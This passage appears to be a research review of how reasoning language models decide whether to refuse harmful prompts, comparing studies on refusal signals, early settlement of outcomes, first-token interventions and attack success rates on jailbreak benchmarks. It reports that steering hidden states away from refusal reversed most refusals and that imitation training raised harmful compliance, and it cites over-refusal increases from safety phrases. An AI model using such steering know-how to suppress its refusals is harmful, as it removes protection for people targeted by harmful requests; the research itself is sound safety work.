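The paper measures this with the normalised onset change. It subtracts the reasoning model's projection from the chat model's at the last prompt token and at the first generated token, then divides the increase in this gap by the average absolute value of the four projections. Suppose the chat model's projection is 10 at both tokens and the reasoning model's falls from 8 to 2. The gap grows by 6, from 2 to 8, and the average absolute value is 7.5, so the normalised onset change is 6/7.5, or 80%.

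The same formula gives 57% if the reasoning model stays at 8 while the chat model climbs from 10 to 16. The percentages therefore measure how far the two models diverge, not how much the reasoning model falls, although the plotted curves do show it falling. They can go up to 400%, so 100% doesn't mean that the signal has disappeared.

The next table gives the results for 100 harmful prompts per pair. The starting models come from a list in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

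| DeepSeek model | Starting model | Chat model in the pair | Onset change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 189% | 180–200% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20% | 15–25% |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 100% | 91–109% |

The intervals reflect variation between prompts. They don't cover the uncertainty that comes from choosing particular heads or a particular chat model for comparison.

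The 7B result is much weaker than the others. Its interval excludes zero, so the gap does widen, but only by a fifth of the average projection. An imperfect match between the models may partly explain this, since the 7B model descends from a mathematics variant of Qwen2.5 and its partner doesn't. *First Token Matters* acknowledges the mismatch in a footnote, which gives the instruction-tuned version of the mathematics model as the starting point and argues that the two models still belong to the same base family. Vectors from a less closely related model could fit the 7B model poorly and miss part of a larger drop.

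However, the steering test is evidence against a very poor fit. Steering moved the 7B model's attack success rate up by 28 points and down by 32, compared with 30 and 24 for the 8B model. The vectors seem to work about equally well in both models, so the 7B model's drop may really be small. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the drop causes harmful answers, because the 7B model is less safe than the 8B model.

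### What the comparison with a chat model shows

None of the three reasoning models was trained from the chat model it is compared with. The 8B and 14B models share a base model with their chat counterparts, which were instruction-tuned separately. The comparison shows that, at the first token, a reasoning model lacks a signal that a related chat model has. The word "collapse" suggests that training the model to reason removed this signal, but the comparison is weaker evidence for that.

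The two models are also at different stages. The chat model is starting its answer, often with the "I" of "I'm sorry", while the reasoning model is only starting its trace, so its first word need not indicate a later refusal. The experimenters found that the vast majority of responses from the two small models begin with words like "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that end in a refusal. When they converted last-layer hidden states into word probabilities, "Okay" got 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45.

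The hidden state at a token depends heavily on the token itself, so some of the gap may only reflect the difference between "Okay" and "I". Forcing both models to start with the same word would remove this difference. The experimenters also don't report separate projections for harmful prompts that the reasoning model eventually refuses, so the drop may be just as large before a refusal. The evidence for the cliff has the same omission.

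Harmless prompts are a partial control. On these, the 8B model's projection also drops noticeably around the first token, while the 7B model's stays fairly stable. So the model with the largest onset change shows some of the drop even when there is nothing to refuse. The paper reports that the drop isn't unique to harmful prompts but is less consistent on harmless ones.

Another analysis traces the choice of "Okay" over "Sorry" back to words in the prompt. For each prompt, the experimenters divided the largest contribution from a structural token, such as "Write" or a line break, by the largest contribution from a harmful word. The ratio averaged 3.50 when the reasoning model later gave a harmful answer and 3.28 when it later refused. The model seems to open with "Okay" mainly because it has been asked for something, and the small difference between the two ratios suggests that the opening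 word is a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse.

### Changing the first token

Onset refusal collapse gets better support from interventions. The experimenters made the two small models begin their reasoning with a safety-related word or phrase and then continue freely. The longest phrase, "Let's think about safety first", comes from Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, who report almost exactly the same rates for the unmodified models. In a separate test, the experimenters added the refusal vectors to the hidden states at the first generated token only, using a small neural network to choose how strongly to add them in each layer. These are the attack success rates on StrongReject:

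| Change at the first token | 7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| The single token "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Safety phrases of 2 to 8 tokens | 15.7–27.8% | 3.5–10.5% |
| Refusal vectors added | 15.0% | 7.4% |

A single opening word removes more than half of the 7B model's harmful answers and nearly nine tenths of the 8B model's. Longer phrases aren't reliably better. The start of the trace matters, since the models wrote everything after the opening themselves and their answers still changed.

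It is harder to say whether these changes work by reversing the collapse. "Safety" lowers the attack success rate by 29 points for the 7B model and 33 points for the 8B model, and the refusal vectors lower it by 34 and 30. These reductions are similar in both models, although the onset change is more than nine times as large in the 8B model. If the interventions worked by reversing the drop, they should have helped the 8B model more.

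The first word also affects reasoning unrelated to safety. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the same two models on mathematics problems, where traces that start with "Okay" or "Alright" tend to be longer than those that start with "To" or "First". They took existing traces, replaced only the first word, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. When "First" replaced an opening associated with longer traces, the average length of the remaining reasoning fell from 1,019 tokens to 347 for the 7B model and from 1,348 to 666 for the 8B model. The models still answered most of the questions correctly.

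Liu and colleagues held the text after the first word fixed, so the effect can't come only from the text that the word leads to. They found that the first word mainly affects predictions at a small share of later positions, which also attend to it more. Blocking attention from these positions to the first word reduced the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" traces by 51 to 96%. An opening such as "Safety" could influence a trace in the same way long after the model has written that word.

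This finding also makes the lack of a neutral opening word a bigger problem. Starting with "Safety" brings up safety, but it also replaces "Okay". That replacement may shorten the reasoning, and both models are much safer when they don't reason at all. Forcing the traces to start with "First" would show how much of the gain comes from removing "Okay".

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a control in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, which studies reasoning models that also take images. They compared short phrases for correcting a trace that a safety classifier had flagged. "Wait, think again" left the next reasoning steps below the safety threshold, while "Wait, think safely" brought them above it. So mentioning safety probably accounts for much of the effect in the distilled models too, though nobody has tested this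 directly.

Some of the gain may come from the models refusing more in general. The eight-token phrase raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5.2% to 22.4% for the 8B model and from 13.2% to 38.0% for the 7B model. *First Token Matters* doesn't report these figures for the single word or the refusal vectors.

### A learned opening token

The experimenters also trained an artificial opening token, SafeToken. Its embedding starts as a copy of the one for "Safety". Training on 1,000 examples changes only SafeToken's embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in the 8B model and 3,584 in the 7B model. With SafeToken between the prompt and the trace, attack success on StrongReject falls to 2.2% for the 8B model and 4.8% for the 7B model.

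The gain is smaller on WildJailbreak, where the rates fall from 50.8% to 23.2% and from 52.7% to 24.9%. The researchers suggest that jailbreak prompts make it harder for the model to recognize harm, a problem SafeToken isn't meant to fix. Over-refusal on XSTest rises to 11.6% for the 8B model and 37.2% for the 7B model.

SafeToken also keeps the 8B model's projection from collapsing at the start, and it stays higher through the reasoning that follows. This fits the paper's account, but a trace that discusses safety from the beginning might have a higher projection whatever caused the model to write it.

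To check that the position matters, the experimenters trained a second token in the same way but placed it before the user's prompt. Attack success on StrongReject was then 41.9% for the 8B model and 64.9% for the 7B model, both higher than with no token. A learned token works much better at the start of the trace than at the start of the prompt. The refusal cliff occurs at the end of the trace, where the experimenters tried neither a learned token nor the refusal vectors.

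Adding refusal vectors at the first token reduces harmful answers, but it might also do so at many other positions, so this result doesn't show that the failure occurs at that token. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* makes a more informative comparison in a chat model whose answer had to begin with "Sure, here is". Adding a harm direction restored refusal in 42% of cases over the first half of the response, 9% at the onset alone and 6% over the second half, even at double strength. A similar test in the distilled models could compare adding the vectors at the first token, in mid-trace and at the end-of-thinking template, with the total strength held constant.

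The interventions also don't rule out a failure at the template. A trace that begins with "Safety" may go on to contain different arguments, and the suppression heads that Yin and colleagues describe might respond to those arguments differently. Changing the start could then prevent a failure at the end. The text and the hidden states may both matter, since *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they carry refusal jointly in the 8B model.

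*First Token Matters* cites Yin and colleagues only in passing, among studies of other safety failures, and doesn't compare the two findings, which are hard to reconcile as they stand. In the same 7B and 8B models, Yin and colleagues find a strong refusal signal through most of the reasoning, while *First Token Matters* finds that the signal has already fallen when the reasoning starts. If the models have lost their refusal signal by the time they write "Okay", attention heads should have little left to suppress at the template.

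## Experiments that find the outcome settled early in the trace

Two kinds of experiment show that the model's answer is often settled long before the end-of-thinking template. In one, researchers try to predict the answer from an early hidden state. In the other, they keep the beginning of a trace, run the model from there many times and count how often it refuses. Both are more direct tests than looking for a drop in a refusal signal, which doesn't show when the answer becomes fixed, whether the drop comes at the first generated token or at the template.

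### Predicting the answer from the first token

Ri and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They gave each model 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised requests from WildJailbreak, and 6,750 harmless prompts, many of which look harmful. Four classifier models judged each final answer, which counted as a refusal if at least three classified it as one.

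They then trained a logistic regression to predict this verdict from the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reasoning trace. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a refused prompt higher than an answered one, was between 0.84 and 0.95. Pooling the harmful and harmless prompts raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.97, since a probe can then also benefit from telling the two kinds apart.

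AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks prompts. To test yes-or-no predictions, Ri and colleagues chose a cut-off and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliant answers. It ranged from 76% to 88%. The first word predicted the outcome poorly, with a pooled AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60. Probes trained at 20 positions in the user's prompt also did poorly at all but the last few, where performance rose sharply. Probes can therefore predict the outcome from about the point where the model finishes reading the request.

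This probe avoids two weaknesses of Yin and colleagues' probe. Its training data include harmful prompts that the model answered, and it makes its predictions at the same token position where it was trained. Its results are good evidence that the first token's hidden state carries information about the eventual answer.

However, an outcome can be predictable before it is settled. Ri and colleagues generated one response per prompt for this test, so the probe predicts which prompts a model refuses. It can't predict which runs of the same prompt end in refusal. The hidden state at the first token depends only on the prompt and that token. If a model begins ten traces for the same prompt with "Okay" and refuses in four, the hidden state at that token is the same in all ten, so no probe could use it to tell them apart.

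A model might also refuse a plainly dangerous request every time because its reasoning always reaches the same conclusion. An observer who knew the model well could then predict the refusal from the prompt, even though the model reached it only by reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues make the same point about their own experiment, noting that a model can decide during the trace and still give consistent answers.

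The probe may succeed partly by recognising kinds of prompts. The harmful prompts came from two sources, and GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 23.0% of those from WildJailbreak and 44.9% of those from FORTRESS. Knowing only the source of each prompt would give an AUROC of about 0.59, so the probe must use much more than the source. But topic and phrasing could also help it. A classifier trained on the text of the prompts would show how much of the probe's success they explain.

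*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows that models doing arithmetic can give the right answer long before they commit to it. The experimenters asked models for a direct answer at successive points in a trace, and counted a model as committed only from the point after which all its answers were correct. The models could often answer correctly straight after the prompt, but they got worse partway through the reasoning and mostly committed near the end.

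An early warning signal can also fail to predict refusal. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports that a safety-concern signal appeared in a medical model as it read 11 of the 14 harmful requests it later refused, and none of 20 harmless ones. But the same signal appeared for all six harmful requests the model answered. Signals of refusal itself appeared mostly after the model began to write. The sample is tiny, and the probe that Ri and colleagues trained does separate refused from answered harmful prompts.

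An intervention gives stronger evidence of an early decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) intervened on the choice between calling an external tool and answering without it. A linear probe could predict this choice, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states along the corresponding direction reversed the choice in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often went on to justify the new choice in its trace. The nearest equivalent for refusal is in *First Token Matters*, which locates onset refusal collapse at the first generated token and applies steering there.

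### The refusal valley

To follow the signal through the trace, Ri and colleagues used a version of the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between two groups with the spread inside them. They took 100 evenly spaced positions in each trace and sorted the traces by whether the final answer was a refusal. At each position t they computed

J(t) = |μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)|² / (V_R(t) + V_C(t))

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average hidden states of the traces that end in refusal and in compliance. V_R and V_C are the variances within the two groups, summed over the entries of the hidden state.

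Suppose a hidden state has only one entry, which averages 3 in the refusal group and 1 in the compliance group, with a variance of 1 in each. The ratio is (3 − 1)²/(1 + 1), or 2. If the averages stay the same but both variances rise to 4, the groups overlap more and the ratio falls to 4/8, or 0.5.

In all four models, the Fisher ratio starts high, falls through the body of the trace and rises again as the reasoning ends. Ri and colleagues call this U-shape the refusal valley. They found it in five more models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is one of the two models in which Yin and colleagues examined the cliff most closely. For that model, Ri and colleagues report only the Fisher ratio, not the other tests.

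The valley could come from the mix of tokens at each position, even if the hidden states carry information about the outcome throughout the trace. Hidden states depend heavily on the current token. Most traces begin with one of a few words, and many probably end with a full stop, but position 50 could fall on almost any word, so the variance within each group should be greatest in the middle. This alone could produce a U-shape, as in the example with one entry. The ratio also adds up variance over thousands of entries, most of which have nothing to do with refusal. A probe trained at position 50 might still predict the outcome well, but Ri and colleagues trained their probe for the trace only at the first token.

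Another possible explanation for the rise at the end is that many models will have written something like "I should decline" by then. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that choose whether to act or abstain, warns that hidden states taken after the reasoning may contain information copied from the text. Probes at four points in the trace also showed the decision forming late in that setting.

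The measured range also stops just before the cliff. Ri and colleagues remove the markers that open and close the reasoning before numbering the positions, so their last position is the final token of the reasoning text. Yin and colleagues locate the cliff in the template that follows. The refusal valley therefore can't confirm or rule out a fall at the template, but it does show that refusing and complying traces can be told apart again before the template begins.

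This is compatible with a high plateau. Refusing and complying traces could both score 0.9 on the refusal probe and still differ along other directions, which would raise the Fisher ratio without changing the probe score. Ri and colleagues say their results complement the cliff and don't claim to refute it. But if the hidden states at the end of the text already distinguish the two outcomes, the difference needn't arise in the template.

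### Continuation variance

Testing whether the start of a trace fixes the outcome doesn't require reading hidden states. Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt and cut each one at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length. From every cut they sampled eight final answers and calculated the share that were refusals, q. They then averaged over the traces to get what they call the continuation variance:

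continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

The value for one cut trace is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. If one of the eight is a refusal, q is 0.125 and the value is 4 × 0.125 × 0.875, or 0.44. For example, a prompt might have six cut traces whose answers all agree, one where a single answer differs from the rest, and one with an even split. The continuation variance is then (0.44 + 1)/8, or 0.18. If a fair coin toss decided each answer, the expected value would be 0.875, slightly below 1 because eight tosses usually don't split evenly.

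At the 20% cut, the continuation variance was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that a model mostly follows the course set by its opening and rarely revises it.

The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion. A low continuation variance shows that answers from the same cut agree with each other, but not that they agree with answers from a later cut. If a model refuses eight times out of eight from the 20% cut and complies eight times out of eight after the full trace, the continuation variance is 0 at both points even though the answer has reversed.

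Whether this matters depends on what the model does after the cut. If it resumes its reasoning, agreement among the runs means that the first 20% largely fixes the outcome. If it has to answer at once, agreement shows only what it would say if stopped there. The description of the experiment mentions sampling only final responses, which suggests that the model has to answer at once. In a related test of thinking budgets, Ri and colleagues say explicitly that they force the model to answer after the cut.

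In that test, more thinking tended to make most of the models comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, but it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point, by hiding the end-of-thinking marker, made little further difference.

Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority verdict was the same in both modes for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful, so thinking changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of the prompts in any group.

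The small DeepSeek models seem to depend on their traces much more. When Jiang and colleagues left the trace empty, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's share of safe answers on StrongReject rose by 63 percentage points, so the verdict must have changed for at least 63% of the prompts. The finding that thinking changes little may therefore not hold for the models in which the cliff is best documented.

### Changes of mind in the text

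Reasoning traces often look like deliberation. A model might write that a request could be dangerous, then that the user probably wants material for a novel, and then that it should still be careful. Ri and colleagues tested whether such passages affect the answer. They sampled four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, and had three other language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. They counted each change from one leaning to the other as an oscillation.

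Only 15 to 34% of the traces contained an oscillation. For each oscillation, the experimenters cut the trace just before and just after the change and sampled 100 final answers from each cut. They called the outcome locked if the refusal rate before the change was already at most 5% or at least 95%. For example, if a model refuses in 2 of 100 answers sampled before it raises a safety concern and in 3 of 100 sampled afterwards, the outcome was already locked when the concern appeared.

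Between 72.8 and 76.6% of oscillations occurred while the outcome was locked. Of all oscillations, 71 to 92% made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate. When an oscillation did have a significant effect, the refusal rate moved in the direction the text suggested in 87 to 98% of cases. These models do seem to genuinely reconsider, but rarely.

The three labelling models agreed fully on 64.4% of sentences, so some of the recorded oscillations may be labelling errors, which would have no effect. The cuts also interfere with the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used forced answers on mathematics, logic and science questions. It describes the request for an answer as a mild intervention that can push a model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. It also cautions against concluding that the tokens after the model commits do nothing.

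The same analysis helps explain the effect of safety phrases at the start of a trace. When Ri and colleagues made Phi-4-Reasoning begin with "Let's think about safety first", the attack success rate fell from 47.3% to 31.9%, but the share of harmless prompts the model refused rose from 38.5% to 71.9%. Oscillations fell from 0.66 to 0.12 per trace. The phrase appears to have pushed the model towards refusal from the start without making it assess requests more carefully.

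Training can change how early the outcome is predictable. After fine-tuning on reasoning traces from outside sources, such as STAR-1, the AUROC of the first-token probe fell by 0.11 on average, but it hardly changed after fine-tuning on traces the models had written themselves.

### Repeating the trace and repeating the answer

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the variation between runs on the same prompt, which a probe at the first token can't detect. They collected 1,946 prompts from five benchmarks and added 500 borderline ones for this test. They generated five traces for each prompt and five answers for each trace, so most prompts had 25 answers. They rated each answer on their graded scale, where 0 is a refusal and 1 is full compliance.

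They compared two standard deviations. The first covers all the answers to a prompt, and the second covers only the answers that follow the same trace, averaged over the traces. If every answer after three of the traces scores 0 and every answer after the other two scores 1, the first standard deviation is 0.49 and the second is 0. All the variation then comes from the choice of trace. Averaged over prompts, the results were:

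| Model | Only the prompt fixed | Prompt and trace fixed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Holding the trace fixed removes about half the spread in the two small DeepSeek models and almost all of it in GPT-OSS-20B. But GPT-OSS-20B rarely gives different verdicts on the same prompt even when the trace varies (first column), largely because it refuses so often.

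Part of the reduction is a statistical effect. Suppose that 24 of a prompt's answers score 0 and one stray answer scores 1, for reasons unrelated to its trace. The standard deviation of all 25 is 0.20. Within traces, it is 0.40 for the trace with the stray answer and 0 for the other four, which averages to 0.08, a reduction of 59%. Such strays could account for some of the reduction in the three distilled models, but not for a reduction of 93%.

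For the distilled models, individual prompts provide better evidence. On one request about identity theft, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five traces, and all ten answers to each trace received the same score, which was 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 across the five. This pattern would be extremely unlikely if the trace had no influence, so for prompts like this one, the model's answer depends on which trace it writes.

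But this experiment can't locate the decision within the trace, or even show that it precedes the template. When the prompt and trace are the same, the hidden states at the template are also the same, so attention heads there compute the same output every time. The answers would agree even if those heads alone determined whether the model refused. To find out when the outcome is settled, a researcher has to let the rest of the trace vary.

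### The opening sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on 32 prompts each. They kept the first sentence of each trace, then the first two, and so on, and from each point had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times. The model could continue reasoning, so agreement among the ten runs means that the text so far had largely fixed the outcome.

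In the distilled model, the spread of scores fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the spread narrowed gradually along the trace. The two models differ in size and training, so Yamaguchi and colleagues can't say which difference is responsible. They suggest that a distilled model may learn to imitate the form of deliberation without its function, since it copies its teacher's traces instead of working out its own strategies.

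They chose these prompts because the answers varied a lot between traces but hardly at all after the same trace. The experiment therefore excludes prompts that a model always refuses or always answers, whose outcome may be fixed before the trace starts, and those whose answers vary after the same trace.

To test the effect of the opening sentence, Yamaguchi and colleagues made the distilled Llama model start with sentences from its own earlier traces and sampled 15 continuations of each. On the identity theft request, the average score was 0.00 when the model opened by saying that "someone is asking me" and 0.98 when it opened by saying that it was "trying to figure out how someone might" commit the crime. Both openings mention the crime, but only the first describes it as a request from another person.

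The distinction isn't reliable. Another opening on the same request also began with the model trying to figure something out, but it scored only 0.18. The first sentence also doesn't always determine the outcome. Of the 28 openings that Yamaguchi and colleagues list for six prompts, 16 gave an average score of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The other 12 gave averages in between, which left the rest of the trace more room to affect the outcome.

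The same sentences had similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had not written them. The two models' average scores fell on the same side of 0.5 for 23 of the 28 openings, and the Qwen model was more compliant on the other five. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so they may have inherited the same associations between openings and outcomes. Testing the sentences on DeepSeek-R1, or on a model with another teacher, would help check this.

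These results also explain why the first token's text predicts so little. "Okay" opens traces of both kinds, and the informative words come after it. For prompts that could go either way, the outcome seems to be settled within the first sentence rather than at the first token.

### Steering with and without the trace

Yang and colleagues tried to overturn refusals in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench that the model had refused and steered its hidden states away from refusal. They compared the results when the model kept its original trace, had no trace, or wrote a new one while being steered.

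Steering reversed 39% of the refusals when the original trace was kept, 70% when there was no trace, and 94% when the model wrote a new trace under steering. The text of the original trace evidently helps to sustain the refusal, even when steering pushes the hidden states the other way. A new trace instead reinforces the effect of the steering.

In a final condition, Yang and colleagues gave the unsteered model the traces it had written under steering, and it complied with 48% of the requests. So the text alone can produce a good part of the effect, but without steering the model went back to refusing at least 46 requests that it had answered under steering, even though the traces were the same.

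These results call for some caution because Yang and colleagues tested a single model and always let it choose the most probable next token, so they saw only one trace per prompt in each condition. Their starting point is also hard to reconcile with the experiments by Yin and colleagues, in which the same model gave harmful answers to 32.0% of JailbreakBench, a benchmark with 100 harmful requests in total. Different sampling or a different judge could explain the discrepancy.

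Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals they had collected by searching for phrases. Yang and colleagues tested a similar search, for phrases such as "I'm sorry", on 50 responses they had labelled by hand. It found only 36% of the refusals but flagged no compliant answers. Yin and colleagues' examples are therefore probably real refusals, but they may represent only the most formulaic kind.

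### Whether the closing tokens decide anything

These experiments suggest a different interpretation of the cliff. If the opening sentence often determines whether the distilled Llama model will comply, that choice is mostly settled before the model reaches the template, and the final tokens may just carry it out. On this account, the refusal score falls there because the model stops writing about the request and starts an answer whose direction was set much earlier. A probe trained to predict the answer from the last template token would register the change at that point.

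Even if the drop in refusal is predictable, it still occurs and has a mechanism. Suppose a certain opening always leads to a kind of trace that activates the suppression heads, and their output always produces compliance. The opening then predicts the answer perfectly. But if switching off the heads at the template makes the model refuse, the heads are a necessary step between the opening and the answer. Resampling can't detect this step because it doesn't intervene at the template, and ablating the heads throughout the trace can't show that the step occurs at the template.

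The disagreement partly comes from asking two different questions about the same point in a trace: whether the model would refuse if it had to answer now, and whether it will refuse if it continues. Thinking clipping answers the first, and the sentence experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues answer the second. A made-up trace that ends in a harmful answer shows how far apart the two can be:

| Point in the trace | Refusals if it must answer now | Refusals if it continues |
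|---|---|---|
| After the opening sentence | 90% | 5% |
| Halfway | 70% | 2% |
| End of the reasoning text | 0% | 0% |

The outcome is settled almost immediately according to the second measure, but the model is still inclined to refuse halfway through the trace according to the first. A refusal score that stays high mid-trace could reflect the first measure, in which case the plateau and the early settlement could both be real. This would also fit Yin and colleagues' finding that cutting traces short led to more refusals.

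Early settlement is harder to reconcile with the claim that these models keep a strong intention to refuse until the last few tokens. If a model complies in 15 out of 15 continuations of its first sentence, it doesn't have an intention to refuse in the sense of being likely to refuse. "Intention" could still describe what the model would do if its reasoning were stopped or certain attention heads were switched off, but a high refusal score doesn't establish what would happen under either intervention.

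Some results still allow for the closing tokens to affect the outcome. In the distilled Llama model, answers to the same trace vary, with an average standard deviation of 0.108, so the text doesn't fix every outcome. When Yang and colleagues stopped steering, the model went back to refusing in at least 46 cases, even though the text was the same. Something in the model's hidden states overrode a trace that had led to compliance, which is the opposite of what happens at a refusal cliff.

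## Whether the cliff is general or specific to some models

Yin and colleagues say the cliff occurs in "many" poorly aligned reasoning models, but most of their detailed evidence comes from two small distilled ones. Their paper and three others, by Ri and colleagues, Yamaguchi and colleagues, and the team behind *First Token Matters*, together cover 17 models. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B appears in all four.

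In the table below, a blank means none of the four papers reports a measurement. "Not stated" means Yin and colleagues say they tested the model but don't give its result by name in their text.

| Model | Refusal cliff | Onset refusal collapse | Refusal valley | Outcome settles early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | yes | yes | yes | yes, on selected prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | weak | | opening sentences have similar effects |
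| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | not stated | yes | | |
| RealSafe-R1-7B, RealSafe-R1-8B | not stated | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | | | yes | |
| Qwen3-8B | | | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-9B | | | yes | |
| Qwen3-Thinking | little or none | | | |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | little or none | | yes | yes |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | | | yes | |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | | | yes | yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | | | yes | yes after a fifth of the trace, but gradually by sentence |
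| QwQ, Skywork-OR1, Hermes4 | not stated | | | |

The valley and the cliff don't always occur together. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has both, while Phi-4-Reasoning has a valley and little or no cliff. Both models also show early settling, so the valley and early settling can't be used to tell whether a model has a cliff.

*First Token Matters* tested for onset refusal collapse only in DeepSeek's distilled models, so nobody knows whether safer reasoning models have it too. The paper also tested its remedy, the learned opening token, on Qwen3-8B, where attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 39.8% to 16.4%. The remedy may therefore work whether or not a model has the collapse.

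### Low safety scores

Yin and colleagues find the cliff in models that do poorly on safety benchmarks. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an accurate probe must give a low final score when a model is about to comply. A model's safety score also depends heavily on the benchmark. Ri and colleagues report these attack success rates (%), using the average verdict of four classifiers:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
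|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| JailbreakBench | 29.8 | 15.1 | 11.9 | 7.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.7 | 68.0 | 47.6 | 23.0 |
| FORTRESS | 91.2 | 88.7 | 51.1 | 44.9 |

Phi-4-Reasoning looks very safe on AdvBench but complies with almost half of the WildJailbreak prompts. If its final refusal score were 0.95 before a refusal and 0.05 before a harmful answer, the rates in the table would give an average final score of 0.92 on AdvBench and 0.52 on WildJailbreak. If the mid-trace score were around 0.9 on both benchmarks, the average curve would show a large drop on WildJailbreak and none on AdvBench.

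Yin and colleagues don't specify in their text which benchmark they used for their curves, so Phi might only lack a cliff because the prompts were easy. Harder prompts might not reveal one either. WildJailbreak's adversarial requests are written to disguise their purpose, and a model that doesn't detect the harm may have a low refusal score throughout.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

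Both models with clearly documented cliffs are distilled. Yin and colleagues name two models with little or no cliff, Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, and class both as trained with reinforcement learning. That classification is doubtful, but if it is correct, the pattern suggests that distillation causes the cliff.

Ri and colleagues say that Phi-4-Reasoning was trained by supervised fine-tuning alone, and that Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus also had reinforcement learning. If they are right, a model can learn to reason by supervised fine-tuning, as the distilled DeepSeek models did, without acquiring a cliff.

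The status of Qwen3-Thinking is also unclear, because the training of Qwen3 models differs with their size, which Yin and colleagues don't give.

QwQ and Skywork-OR1 could show whether the cliff occurs without distillation. Yin and colleagues make no exception for reinforcement learning in their general description of the cliff, so it would cover either model if that model did poorly on the safety benchmarks. But they don't state in the text whether either model has a cliff. QwQ would be the better test, because Skywork AI built Skywork-OR1 by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled models, and a cliff in Skywork-OR1 could be left over from the distillation.

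### Missing or damaged safety training

The two small DeepSeek models have no documented safety training of their own, but GPT-OSS-20B was trained with deliberative alignment, which Yamaguchi and colleagues describe in two stages. The model first learns from examples to recall written safety rules and reason about them in its trace. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with another model judging whether its answers are safe. Nobody has published a refusal-score curve for GPT-OSS-20B, so it isn't known whether this training prevents a cliff.

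Imitating another model's reasoning can undo safety training. In *First Token Matters*, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 38.3% on StrongReject and from 1.2% to 28.7% on AdvBench after training on the SafeChain data, whose safe responses come from a larger DeepSeek distilled model. The unmodified DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a similar rate on StrongReject, 37.3%.

Ri and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Training on STAR-1 raised its attack success rate from 26.5% to 71.7% on their harder prompts. ThinkSafe, a method that trains the model on safe responses it wrote itself, lowered the rate to 18.8%. The two methods also differ in other ways, including how many weights they change, so the source of the traces may not explain the whole difference.

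A researcher could hold the model family constant by plotting Qwen3-8B's refusal scores on the same direct requests before and after the SafeChain training. If a cliff appeared only afterwards, the additional training would have to be the cause, not Qwen3's architecture or original training. Comparing only the traces that end in harmful answers would show whether the training changed the shape of the curve or just the number of harmful answers.

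### The distilled models and RealSafe-R1

The RealSafe models, which are DeepSeek's distilled models with further safety training, offer the clearest comparison between distilled models with and without such training.

If RealSafe-R1-7B has no cliff, then DeepSeek's distillation doesn't always produce one. Yin and colleagues' text doesn't give the result for either RealSafe model, but the final refusal score would almost certainly be high, because a model that refuses nearly every request must end with a high score if its probe works. The lack of a cliff would therefore confirm that safety training changes the answers, but it wouldn't show that the training repaired a mechanism that suppresses refusal.

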